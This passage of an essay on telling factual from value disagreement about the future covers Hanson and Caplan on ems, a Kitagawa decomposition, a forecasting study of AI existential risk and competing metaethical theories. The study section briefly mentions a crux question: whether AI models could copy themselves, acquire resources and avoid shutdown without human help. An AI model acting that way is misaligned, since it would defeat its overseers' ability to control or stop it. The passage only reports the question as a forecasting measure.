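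Hanson's rating of 5 also depends on a forecast. He rates the em era above a future without AI because he thinks it gives civilisation a better chance of lasting. If someone convinced him that the ems would destroy themselves within two years and leave nothing behind, he would presumably lower it without changing his values.

Neither man says enough about how humans would go extinct. Humans could disappear within a year because robots killed them, which is what Caplan pictures, or because they all chose to become ems. Peter Gerdes, a commenter, doubted that the extinction would be permanent. He thought building a human genome and the cells to carry it would be much easier than scanning a brain, so ems could bring humans back.

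Suppose the two men agree that robots kill everyone, nobody brings humans back, and the ems flourish for a very long time. They could still disagree for three reasons.

One question is whether ems are conscious. If Caplan thinks they feel nothing, his remark about an infinite population follows easily, because beings without experiences have none in total, however many there are. Gerdes found Hanson's ratings quite reasonable provided that ems have experiences, and asked why replacing brain cells with chips that do the same job would be worse than replacing an arm. Hanson accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of many atoms with eight protons (oxygen) are conscious *or* have moral value, and called this a numerological theory of morality. But being conscious and having moral value are separate claims. To find out which one Caplan relies on, we could ask him to suppose that ems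 are exactly as conscious as he is. If he then accepts something like Hanson's 4.9, the dispute was about a fact, though perhaps one nobody can verify.

If he still objects, he may deny that value adds up across beings. Hanson sums the value of the whole future, so enough good em lives can outweigh the loss of all biological humans. Someone could accept that each em's life is worth as much as a human life and still deny that any number of them makes up for killing everyone now alive. To test how much Hanson's rating depends on adding up lives, we could ask him to rate a version in which the ems are no more numerous than the humans they replace and last no longer than humans would have. If his rating fell steeply, most of the original rating came from the size of the em population and the length of its future.

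Or Caplan may think that humans have special value. A commenter called Jared proposed a case that comes close to isolating this view. You wake up tomorrow to find that everyone now runs on a computer, with exactly the same mind as before, and that robot bodies cost next to nothing. There are as many minds as yesterday, and they are just as conscious. Jared asked how terrible this would be, from 1 to 10. No answer from Caplan appears under the post. Anyone who calls it a catastrophe must either care about human biology for its own sake or deny that the people who wake up are the ones who went to sleep. The second position again depends on a disputed question about minds.

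Another case may be needed because "humans matter specially" can mean either that the species matters or that the people alive now do. In this case, a disease kills everyone, and machines then raise a much larger human population from frozen embryos. If Caplan also called that the worst thing that ever happened, his main concern would be the deaths of existing people rather than the survival of the species. In his view, new lives would not compensate for those deaths, whether human or em. His complaint that Hanson would surely be horrified to see robots kill everyone Hanson knows suggests that this is at least part of what he means.

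### Measuring the split

Stipulation shows whether values contribute to a disagreement between two people, but not how much they contribute compared with facts. The relative contribution matters when the two disagree about a range of futures, as forecasters usually do, and it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

List the possible worlds so that exactly one of them will come true. For each world, let *p* be the probability that a person gives it and *g* the degree, from 0 to 1, to which she would call it good. Her probability that the future will be good is then

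P(good) = Σ *p* × *g*,

where Σ means that we add up the products for all the worlds. (Strictly, this is a probability only if every *g* is 0 or 1. With values in between, it is the degree of goodness that she expects.) The gap between two people, A and B, splits exactly into two parts:

gap = Σ (difference in *p*) × (mean *g*) + Σ (difference in *g*) × (mean *p*)

Each difference is A's figure minus B's, and each mean is the average of the two. The first sum is the part of the gap due to facts, and the second is the part due to values. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this decomposition in 1955 for comparing rates in two populations. A town may have a higher death rate than its neighbour because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often, and her method shows how much each cause contributes. Here, the probabilities replace the age structure, and the degrees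 of goodness replace the death rates at each age.

Here is an invented example with three worlds.

| World | A's *p* | A's *g* | B's *p* | B's *g* | Gap from facts | Gap from values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do most work, and most people own a share of them | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0 × 0.25 = 0 |
| Machines do most work, a few families own them, and everyone else gets an income | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
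| A war kills most people | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.15 = 0 |

A's probability that the future will be good is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and B's is 0.2. If B adopted A's whole forecast, his probability would rise only to 0.3, so facts account for 0.1 of the 0.7 gap and values account for the other 0.6. A and B would do better to discuss whether a secure income makes up for concentrated ownership than to refine their estimates of the risk of war.

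The split does not always predict how much persuasion would narrow a disagreement. Suppose that A gives the em world a probability of 0.8 and calls it good, that B gives it 0.2 and calls it bad, and that both call every alternative bad. A's probability of a good future is 0.8 and B's is zero, and Kitagawa's formula attributes 0.3 of this gap to facts and 0.5 to values. If A adopts B's forecast, her probability of a good future falls to 0.2, which closes most of the gap. If B adopts A's forecast, his stays at zero, because he considers none of the possible futures good. The formula's 0.3 is the average of the two reductions in the gap, 0.6 and 0, so it treats A and B equally but does not match the effect of persuading either one.

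The totals can also hide a disagreement completely. If two people both give each of two worlds a 50% chance, but disagree about which one is good and which is bad, both their totals are 0.5 and the gap is zero. The rows for the two worlds show the differences, +0.5 and −0.5, so they are worth reading before the totals.

Similarly, a world that both people think very unlikely adds almost nothing to the gap, however bitterly they disagree about its value. Caplan sees almost no chance that robots will wipe out mankind. If Hanson agrees, their dispute about 4.9 hardly affects how good they expect the future to be. The formula measures how much a disagreement contributes to the overall judgement, not how deep it is.

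The most serious problem is that the result depends on how finely the worlds are described. Suppose A and B are both certain that ems will replace humans, and both would call this good if ems are conscious and bad if they are not. A is 90 per cent confident that ems are conscious, and B is 10 per cent confident. If the list has a single entry, "ems replace humans", A will rate it 0.9 and B 0.1, and the formula will attribute the whole gap of 0.8 to values. If the list has separate entries for conscious and unconscious ems, A and B will rate each entry the same, and the formula will attribute the whole gap to facts. The formula counts any factual disagreement that the descriptions leave out as a difference in *g*. The stipulation test therefore has to come first, because the formula's result is only as reliable as the list of worlds that the test produces.

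### A factual disagreement that argument did not settle

Intelligent people can argue for a long time without agreeing even when their dispute isn't about values. A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, is good evidence of this. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 22 people with very different estimates of the danger from AI.

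The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts on the subject. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, recruited largely on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and had to summarise one another's views, which they did well.

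The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Unlike Ord's definition, theirs does not mention humanity's potential or count a lasting dystopia as a catastrophe. People with opposed values could agree on whether such an event had occurred, so the two groups disagreed in belief.

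| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small movement had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started to respond to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4 that spring.

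The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group, would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median sceptic said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but thought there was only a 1 per cent chance of it. These figures are based on opinions from the spring of 2023, and some participants may well think differently now.

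Other questions mattered to only one side. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem of aligning AI with human intentions accepted a theoretical solution to it, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 per cent to 2, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. These are still differences in belief, but they are about what counts as good evidence, so one more piece of evidence is unlikely to remove them.

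The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or push average human well-being below 4 out of 10. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about timing. The groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90 per cent for sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned). But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

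The study shows little about values because it measured probabilities (*p* in the formula) but not ratings (*g*). Still, one sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, since both are far too high. This suggests agreement in attitude despite a large disagreement in belief. Rosenberg and colleagues also wonder whether motives other than finding the truth influenced the forecasts. That would be a case of values shaping beliefs, but their data can't settle whether it happened.

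Later publications also suggest that factual disagreements can be hard to resolve. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on the larger 2022 tournament that led to the collaboration. Specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that nobody had, and 41 per cent said that it was complicated. Those scholars were mostly testing rival theories, so moral differences can hardly explain all their failures to agree.

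A future collaboration could ask its participants to rate how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as estimate its probability. The question about AI displacing humans would be a good place to start. Rosenberg and colleagues note in a footnote that some of their participants might not have seen that outcome as negative, and Hanson and Caplan would presumably have rated it very differently.

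## Deciding what kind of claim the verdict is

Ruth and Dan are considering a future in which most adults work long hours at dull jobs and take a drug that keeps them contented. They have applied the stipulation test and agree on every fact that either could think of: what the drug does to the body, how long the workers live, what they say about their lives, and who makes the money. Ruth still says this future would be terrible, and Dan still says it wouldn't.

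Metaethicists disagree about how to interpret Ruth and Dan's dispute. Anyone who takes a position has to explain what Ruth's sentence means, what (if anything) would make it true, what she and Dan are doing when they dispute it, and whether learning more could settle the dispute.

### Realism

Moral realists think that some value claims are true *stance-independently*, meaning that they are true whatever anyone thinks, feels or prefers. Naturalist realists add that these claims are about the same world that the sciences study.

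Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), starts from what is good for one person. A traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he understood his condition completely, he would want his actual, ignorant self to drink clear fluids. Railton identifies what is good for Lonnie with what this better-informed Lonnie would want for him. He takes moral questions to concern what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally.

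On this account, Ruth's sentence means roughly that the society would badly fail the interests its members would recognise if they knew enough. She and Dan are then disputing a fact, though one with a large "if" in it. They stipulated what the workers say about their lives, but not what the workers would want for themselves after vivid experience of life on and off the drug. Railton could tell them that their list was missing an item, and that psychologists might one day supply it. (His facts depend on what people *would* want, so some philosophers hesitate to call them stance-independent. But they don't depend on what anybody actually thinks of the drugged society.)

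Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), treats goodness as a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, shared effort, recreation and control over one's life. They belong together because each tends to support the others. In Boyd's terms, Ruth could say that the drug breaks up the cluster, since the workers are contented without the friendships and control that usually go with contentment. Whether she is right is again something to investigate.

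G. E. Moore had argued against all views of this type in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone can grant that fully informed people would choose the drugged society and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" *meant* "what fully informed people would choose", the question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is married. Moore thought the question would stay open for any other natural property too, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

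The usual reply is that Moore was too quick to draw a conclusion about goodness itself from the meaning of "good". A chemist in 1800 could know what "water" meant and still wonder what water was made of. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, and it took experiments to find this out. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even though nobody could discover this by reflecting on the word.

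The reply defeats Moore's argument as a proof, but a naturalist who relies on it has to explain how "good" comes to refer to a particular natural property. The explanation is easy for "water", because people used the word for the stuff in rivers, whatever that was. Boyd gives a similar explanation, in which "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s by imagining a planet they called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" as we do, to recommend things and decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use of it. If a visitor from this planet calls the drugged society good and Ruth calls it terrible, Boyd seems forced to say that they are talking about different things. Most people think Ruth and the visitor disagree. If they are right, "good" is less like "water" than the reply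 to Moore assumes. The objection has less force against Railton, because he offers his definitions as reforms to be judged by how well they work.

Moore took goodness to be a simple property that nobody can define in other terms. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), and David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), defend later versions of non-naturalist realism. They hold that no translation into psychology or biology captures what Ruth means. Her sentence is true if the facts about the society, together with some basic truth about value, make the society terrible. Such basic truths are supposed to hold much as truths of arithmetic do. On this view, either Ruth or Dan is wrong. Once the descriptive facts are known, more science won't show which, but hard thinking about similar cases might.

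*David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously* (Faraci 2012) reviews Enoch's case for believing in such truths. Enoch doubts that anyone has a conclusive argument in metaethics, and proposes to count "plausibility points" instead. Some of his points come from an argument about deliberation. Physicists believe in electrons because they can't explain their results without them, and Enoch thinks people may equally believe in whatever they can't deliberate without. When Ruth asks herself whether to vote for the drug programme, she is looking for a right answer, not predicting how she will vote. Since she can't give up deliberating, she is, on his view, entitled to think that there are right answers.

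Faraci points out that a naturalist can accept nearly all of this. Deliberation may require truths about what to do, but those truths could be natural. Enoch's case against naturalism then depends mainly on the intuition that moral facts are "just so different" from natural facts, and naturalists don't share that intuition. Faraci suspects that a naturalist could finish the book more confident of naturalism, having gained the same plausibility points as Enoch without having to believe in non-natural facts.

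### Error theory and the strangeness of moral demands

J. L. Mackie, who defended error theory in *Ethics* (1977), agreed with the non-naturalists about what Ruth means. In his view, she is claiming that the drugged society is objectively bad, in a way that requires people to avoid it regardless of their desires. He denied that anything is bad in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the error theorist to an atheist, who thinks that religious people do make claims about God but that those claims are untrue.

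If Dan means that the society would be morally acceptable, his claim is also untrue, because nothing is morally acceptable. He and Ruth are like two people arguing about the colour of a unicorn. Learning that there are no moral properties would end their argument about whether the society would be bad, but they could still want different things and campaign for them.

Mackie's argument from queerness (meaning strangeness) is that moral claims presuppose reasons that apply to people regardless of their desires, and that such reasons would be unlike anything else we know. Dan has a reason to take a painkiller if he wants less pain, but if a society is terrible, he is supposed to have a reason to oppose it even if he would enjoy it and get rich. Mackie could find nothing in the scientific picture of the world that could give people such reasons.

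A naturalist such as Railton rejects the first step, denying that moral claims imply reasons that hold whatever we want. Other realists accept the first step but deny that such reasons are strange, because reasoning has norms too. Someone who believes a drug is safe only because he wants it to be, when every trial shows otherwise, is reasoning badly whether or not he cares about reasoning well. *Debate*, a defence of moral realism posted on the EA Forum in 2025, compares moral norms to these norms of reasoning. If reasons that hold whatever we want are too strange to exist, then whether someone ought to follow the evidence depends on what he wants, and a good argument for Mackie's conclusion is not enough to oblige his readers to accept it.

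An anti-realist in the comments answered that norms of belief depend on the goal of having accurate beliefs, just as the rules of chess bind only people playing chess. An opponent replied with the example of "grue" emeralds. A stone is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Two people who want accurate beliefs equally could therefore predict different colours for future emeralds, and their shared goal doesn't tell them which prediction is reasonable, though nearly everyone thinks "green" is.

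The emeralds show that it is hard to make all norms depend on goals, but not that there are moral norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold that reasons for action depend on a person's ends without obviously having to hold the same about reasons for belief. Also, a person who reasons badly about a drug's safety is likely to be unpleasantly surprised by the results, which may never happen to a person with peculiar values. So the comparison answers the objection that objective norms would be unique, but realists still have to give some reason to believe in the moral ones.

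David Lewis doubted that there is a definite answer to whether Mackie's first step is correct. He thought that Mackie is right strictly speaking, because genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition, but that loosely speaking we can call something a "value" if it meets most of the conditions. Lewis regarded the choice between these ways of speaking as mainly a matter of temperament.

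### Expressivism and the problem of "if"

A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that a moral sentence states nothing. To say that stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Ruth's sentence would then amount to "Contented drugged workers!", said with horror. Nothing would make it true, and she and Dan would disagree as Stevenson's couple do about the cinema and the symphony. More knowledge would help them agree only if one of their attitudes depended on a belief they hadn't yet discussed.

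Later expressivists give attitudes more structure. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard compares judging what to do to making a plan. On this view, Ruth rules out helping to bring about the drugged society, and her plans cover situations she will never be in, including being a worker who already likes the drug. Simon Blackburn adds attitudes towards other attitudes. On his account, when Ruth says the society would be terrible even if everyone came to love it, she is expressing disapproval of that case too. An expressivist can therefore agree with her that the society's badness doesn't depend on what people think.

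Expressivism fits some facts about how we make moral judgements. We expect someone who sincerely calls a policy terrible to be somewhat inclined to oppose it, which makes sense if the judgement is an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions people's unease about deferring to moral experts. Dan can take a geologist's word about plate tectonics, but most people would think something had gone wrong if he condemned the drugged society only because a professor of ethics told him to.

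The best-known difficulty for expressivism is the Frege–Geach problem, which Peter Geach pressed in the 1960s. Consider this argument:

1. If a world of contented but drugged workers would be terrible, it is wrong to sell the drug to employers.
2. A world of contented but drugged workers would be terrible.
3. Therefore it is wrong to sell the drug to employers.

The argument is plainly valid. But Dan can accept line 1 without disapproving of anything, since he rejects line 2. So "would be terrible" in line 1 can't express his disapproval. If all the phrase does in line 2 is express disapproval, its meaning changes between the lines, and the argument should be invalid, like one that uses "bank" to mean a riverside in one line and a financial institution in the next.

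Gibbard answers that accepting line 1 means ruling out a combination of attitudes, rejecting the drugged society while permitting sales of the drug. On his account, a person who accepts lines 1 and 2 but still permits the sales has inconsistent plans, which is why she can't reasonably stop short of accepting line 3. Critics reply that a clash between attitudes is not a contradiction between beliefs, and that an expressivist must give a similar account of every other construction in which "terrible" can appear, such as "Dan wonders whether it would be terrible". *Debate* calls such repairs "gerrymandered and ad hoc". That seems too harsh, since plans can be inconsistent with one another and people notice when they are. The problem refutes Ayer's simple version but not Gibbard's, though his still needs a good deal of work.

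Blackburn's quasi-realism is an attempt to show that expressivists are entitled to say everything a realist says, including "it is a fact that the drugged society would be terrible". The more he succeeds, the harder it becomes to say how he differs from a realist. One answer is that they explain moral judgements differently. A realist may say that Ruth condemns the society because she has noticed that it is bad, while Blackburn explains her judgement by her sympathies, her upbringing and what the attitude does for people who live together, without needing to mention badness.

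### Relativism, constructivism and evolution

Gilbert Harman compared morality with motion. A book on the seat of a moving train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is *really* moving. Harman thought that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral framework, which he traced to implicit agreements between people. On this view, Ruth's sentence means that the drugged society would be terrible by the standards of the framework she is using, and it is true if the facts about the society make it terrible by those standards.

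If Ruth and Dan share a framework, one of them has misapplied it, and more knowledge or more careful thought could show who. If their frameworks differ, both may be speaking truly. The difficulty is that they then no longer seem to contradict each other, any more than a woman in Oslo who says "it's raining here" contradicts a man in Madrid who says "it isn't raining here". A relativist can answer that they still disagree in attitude, but then attitudes explain much of what relative truth was supposed to explain.

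The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relativism from the idea that morality is up to us, though people often equate the two. Someone could believe that different castes have different duties and that this is simply how the universe is. This person relativises duties to groups, yet holds that no group can change its duties by thinking differently.

According to Sharon Street's constructivism, a claim about what Ruth has reason to do is true if it follows from Ruth's own values together with the non-evaluative facts. Ruth may be wrong about this if she hasn't worked out what her values imply. Perhaps she also thinks that competent adults should decide for themselves what to swallow, and on reflection this value outweighs her horror. But Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who values torturing people above everything else, makes no mistake in valuing it. Ruth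 and Dan might therefore each be right from their own standpoint. More knowledge would lead them to agree only if their values were similar enough to begin with.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argues against looking to stance-independent truths. She observes that natural selection has shaped people's most basic evaluative tendencies, such as caring for their children and returning favours. Charles Darwin had already remarked that if people were reared like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such a species would probably see little wrong with a world of contented workers. A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth.

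Street thinks both answers are bad. If the pressures had nothing to do with the truth, they could have led us to it only by an astonishing coincidence, so our moral beliefs are probably mistaken. The other answer is that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths, but biologists have a simpler explanation. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not such care was objectively good. On Street's own view, truths about value come from the values we happen to have, so there is no coincidence to explain.

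Enoch looks for a third factor that would explain why moral beliefs match moral truths even though neither causes the other. If survival is good, then beliefs that evolved because they helped people survive will tend to favour something that really is good. But "survival is good" is itself one of the beliefs under suspicion. Enoch could answer that nobody can defend any way of forming beliefs without relying on some of its results, since we check our eyesight by looking. However, an intelligent hive-bee could defend killing her brothers in the same way, by assuming that the good of the hive is what matters. Enoch's reply shows that a realist can consistently trust moral beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are trustworthy.

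*Debate* argues instead that evolution made people intelligent, and that intelligent people worked out moral truths much as they worked out that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If evolution alone had shaped our morality, we should expect people to firmly believe that everyone must have as many children as possible. Instead, many people believe that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours, and accept that anyone who ranks peace above a truce, and a truce above war, has to rank peace above war.

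The example about rankings doesn't prove much, since "taller than" has the same feature and people may just be reasoning about comparisons. The concern for distant strangers is better evidence that people can reason their way beyond their evolved sympathies. But that reasoning doesn't show that its starting point was true. Someone who began by caring about her own children might well come to care about everyone's just by being consistent. Naturalist realists have an easier time, because if goodness consists largely in meeting human needs, it would hardly be surprising that creatures with those needs evolved some sensitivity to it, as they did to food. Street can still ask how we know that goodness consists in meeting those needs.

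### The argument from disagreement

Mackie also argued from moral disagreement. People in different societies have disagreed about morality throughout recorded history, and he thought the best explanation was that their moral beliefs reflect different ways of life rather than more or less accurate perceptions of the same moral facts.

Disagreement alone can't establish what kind of claim the verdict is. People can also disagree persistently about matters of fact. In the study of AI risk, the sceptics and the concerned participants still gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that differed by more than a hundredfold after eight weeks. Faraci reports that Enoch gives little or no weight to the disagreements people actually have. Enoch does concede that non-naturalist realism would be slightly less plausible if people would still disagree under ideal conditions.

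Realists can also reply that many moral disputes are factual. Rast (2024) makes this reply precise in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*. A property is "better-making" for two things if having it is enough to make one better than the other, which lacks it. For example, one kitchen knife may be better than another because it is sharper. Rast thinks it would be absurd to call one knife better and deny that it had any property the other lacked. So anyone who calls one thing better has to point to such a property, and whether the thing has it is a matter of fact. Suppose Ruth prefers a version of the drugged society in which workers can stop taking the drug without losing their jobs. An inspector could find out whether they can.

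Rast says his account is compatible with Mackie's error theory and Harman's relativism. This makes sense because the inspector can establish that workers are free to stop, but not that freedom to stop makes a society better. Rast would settle that question by comparing whole theories of value on their merits as theories. This may work in many cases, but two theories could be equally coherent and still rank the two societies differently.

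His analysis does remove much of the evidence for Mackie's argument. Disputes that rest on different beliefs about the facts don't support it, so Mackie needs disputes like the one between Ruth and Dan, which continue after the facts are agreed. These are hard to count because few people go through the list of facts before they argue. Even when a dispute does continue after the facts are agreed, a realist can say that one of the parties is wrong.

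### Are values just another kind of fact?

Hanson described himself to Caplan as an expert on facts, not values, but he argues in *Values Are Facts* that values are a kind of fact. He distinguishes three sorts. The first are the values that best fit what a creature does or would do. Economists often use these, describing a person's choices by assigning numbers to outcomes. The second are the values that best fit a person's attitudes to possible actions, such as approval or surprise. The third are the values that a community enforces through its norms.

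In the drugged society the three could differ. A worker might take the pill every morning, wish he didn't, and live among neighbours who think well of people who do. A social scientist could discover all of this. Hanson advises people who want to know their own values to use such evidence as well as their intuition about the case in hand. They can look at related cases, the reactions of people in other places and periods, their own past behaviour, and the history that produced their minds. Ruth could learn a good deal that way, whatever she thinks about metaethics.

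A commenter objected that Hanson had confused facts about what people value with facts about what is valuable. Everyone agrees that there are facts about what people value. Ruth already knows that the workers value their contentment, but she wants to know whether it is worth having on those terms.

Hanson had anticipated someone who insists on "true real values" unconnected to his three kinds. He answered, "I'm just not sure what you could possibly mean". If the person is asking which acts we might agree are good, Hanson thinks the question is about attitudes again.

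This answer is partly fair. A non-naturalist can't define "valuable" and can only call it a basic idea, which won't help anyone who finds it obscure. But Railton does define it, as what fully informed people would want. That is a fact about attitudes under different conditions, and Hanson explicitly counts facts of that kind. He could therefore accept Railton's naturalism and say that Ruth's question has an answer that nobody yet knows. That answer would still differ from any fact about what people value now.

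Even an expressivist would notice that something else is missing. If "the society would be terrible" merely reported Ruth's attitude, Dan could reply "yes, I know you disapprove of it" and they would have nothing left to argue about. In fact he rejects what she said. An expressivist explains this by saying that Ruth was taking a side rather than reporting which side she is on. Similarly, the worker whose habits, wishes and neighbours point in different directions may know all three facts and still have to decide which of them to act on and whether to take tomorrow's pill. Hanson's facts are evidence for that decision, and on most metaethical views important evidence.

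### A poll of philosophers

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to complete a long questionnaire, and 1,785 (about 23 per cent) did. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 per cent of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism accepted or leaned towards it, and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. Of the 1,636 who answered a related question, 69 per cent favoured cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and 21 per cent favoured non-cognitivism.

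| Position | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Respondents could choose more than one of the five listed positions, which did not include relativism. About 18 per cent chose several or gave an answer that was not on the list.

The figures show that experts have not reached a consensus that values are mere opinion, and that no single account of the verdict has the support of even a third of these philosophers. The respondents do not seem to favour objectivity about everything either, since they split almost evenly on whether aesthetic value is objective (44 per cent) or subjective (41 per cent).

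But the poll is poor evidence about which position is true. People trust meteorologists because their forecasts prove accurate, and philosophers have no comparable record on moral realism. Most respondents work in the analytic tradition. People who suspect that there are no moral truths may also be less likely to choose a career studying them. Respondents may have understood the question differently too. One forum commenter writes, *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”*, but doubts that philosophers' interpretations diverged radically.

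Other groups may answer differently. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, found that most of the ordinary people they studied denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. That result weakens a common argument for realism, that everyone experiences morality as objective and so the burden of proof lies with anti-realists. Neither this result nor the PhilPapers majority settles whether realism is true.

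Philosophers may be useful to an assessor even if their moral beliefs are no more reliable than hers. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) argues that philosophers are well placed to come to understand moral theories, and that this understanding can help others choose between those theories. Ruth could ask a philosopher what accepting constructivism would commit her to, without having to ask how to vote on the drug.

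### Could everyone be wrong about a future?

Imagine that the drug programme goes ahead and that after fifty years nobody objects to it. The workers, their employers and their children all approve. The positions differ on whether they could all be mistaken.

| Position | Could a unanimous verdict be mistaken? |
|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | Yes. The society's value doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. |
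| Naturalist realism | Yes. Everyone may be wrong about what people need, or about what they would want if they knew more. |
| Error theory | Yes, always. A moral verdict is untrue whether it praises the society or condemns it. |
| Expressivism | Nobody would be missing a fact about value. But Ruth can disapprove today of that future approval, and can call it a mistake. |
| Relativism | Yes, if people misapply their own standards. Otherwise it is mistaken only by somebody else's. |
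| Constructivism | Yes, if people have the facts wrong or haven't worked out what their values imply. Otherwise no. |

This difference matters most when a technology changes what people approve of. If the drug makes its users value contentment above everything else, a constructivist has to say that they may be right, from their own standpoint, to call their society good. Ruth can still be right, from hers, to try to prevent it. A non-naturalist can say that the drug has made its users unable to recognize something of value. But if everyone in the future could be wrong about value, then so could everyone now, including Ruth. If realism is true, there is an answer, but she has no guarantee of finding it.

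Much of an assessor's work is the same on every metaethical view. She needs the same forecast of what the drug does. If Ruth condemns the society because she mistakenly believes the drug shortens lives, an expressivist and a realist will both tell her to reconsider. Both will object if she condemns the drug but praises a meditation course with exactly the same effects and can't point to a relevant difference. Ruth can also come to think that her verdict expresses an attitude without caring any less about the workers. An expressivist may fight the drug programme harder than a realist who believes it is objectively terrible.

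## Weighing values that are like preferences

Expressivists, relativists and constructivists all think that a verdict on the future depends in some way on what people value. Many people who hear this conclude that such verdicts can't matter very much. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Values are like preferences, because they depend on what someone favours.
2. Preferences are trivial. Nobody should lose sleep over whether vanilla is better than pistachio.
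3. Therefore values are trivial.

Step 2 could mean that all preferences are trivial or only that some are. The first claim is false, since people prefer not to be tortured and prefer that their children outlive them. The second is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The same reasoning would show that whales are light, because whales are mammals and some mammals, such as mice, are light. Values and tastes in ice cream may both depend on what someone favours and still differ enormously in how much they matter.

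A preference is trivial if its holder wouldn't much mind giving it up, trading it or seeing it overridden. A customer who wants pistachio ice cream will take vanilla if the shop has run out, and forget about it by the evening. Someone who wants her country to remain a democracy will not accept a well-run dictatorship so easily, even if she thinks her love of democracy is only a preference.

The argument is bad, but careful people have shared the worry behind it. In *Religion and Science* (1935), Bertrand Russell held that two people who differ about values differ in taste, as when one likes oysters and the other doesn't, and aren't disagreeing about any truth. He still took his own values seriously enough to go to prison for them, first for opposing the First World War and again at the age of eighty-nine for protesting against nuclear weapons. But he never became comfortable with his theory.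 In 1960 he wrote that he couldn't see how to refute the arguments for the subjectivity of values, yet couldn't believe that the only thing wrong with wanton cruelty was that he didn't like it.

That remark mixes the question of what makes cruelty bad with the question of what a person is doing when she calls it bad. An expressivist can say that cruelty is bad because of what it does to the victim, and that someone who calls it bad is expressing her opposition to it. She isn't claiming that her opposition makes it bad. Russell's discomfort is a much better objection to a cruder subjectivist, who thinks that cruelty is bad *because* he dislikes it.

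The comparison with oysters also makes Russell's theory look worse than it is. He thought that calling something good in itself amounts to wishing that everybody desired it. People who dislike oysters rarely wish that everyone disliked them, but people who hate cruelty do want others to hate it too. So Russell's theory does distinguish the two attitudes, and the distinction doesn't depend on truth.

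### Enoch's three tests

David Enoch, a non-naturalist realist, objects to step 1 and denies that values are like preferences at all. His paper *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* offers three tests for whether a subject is "all about us".

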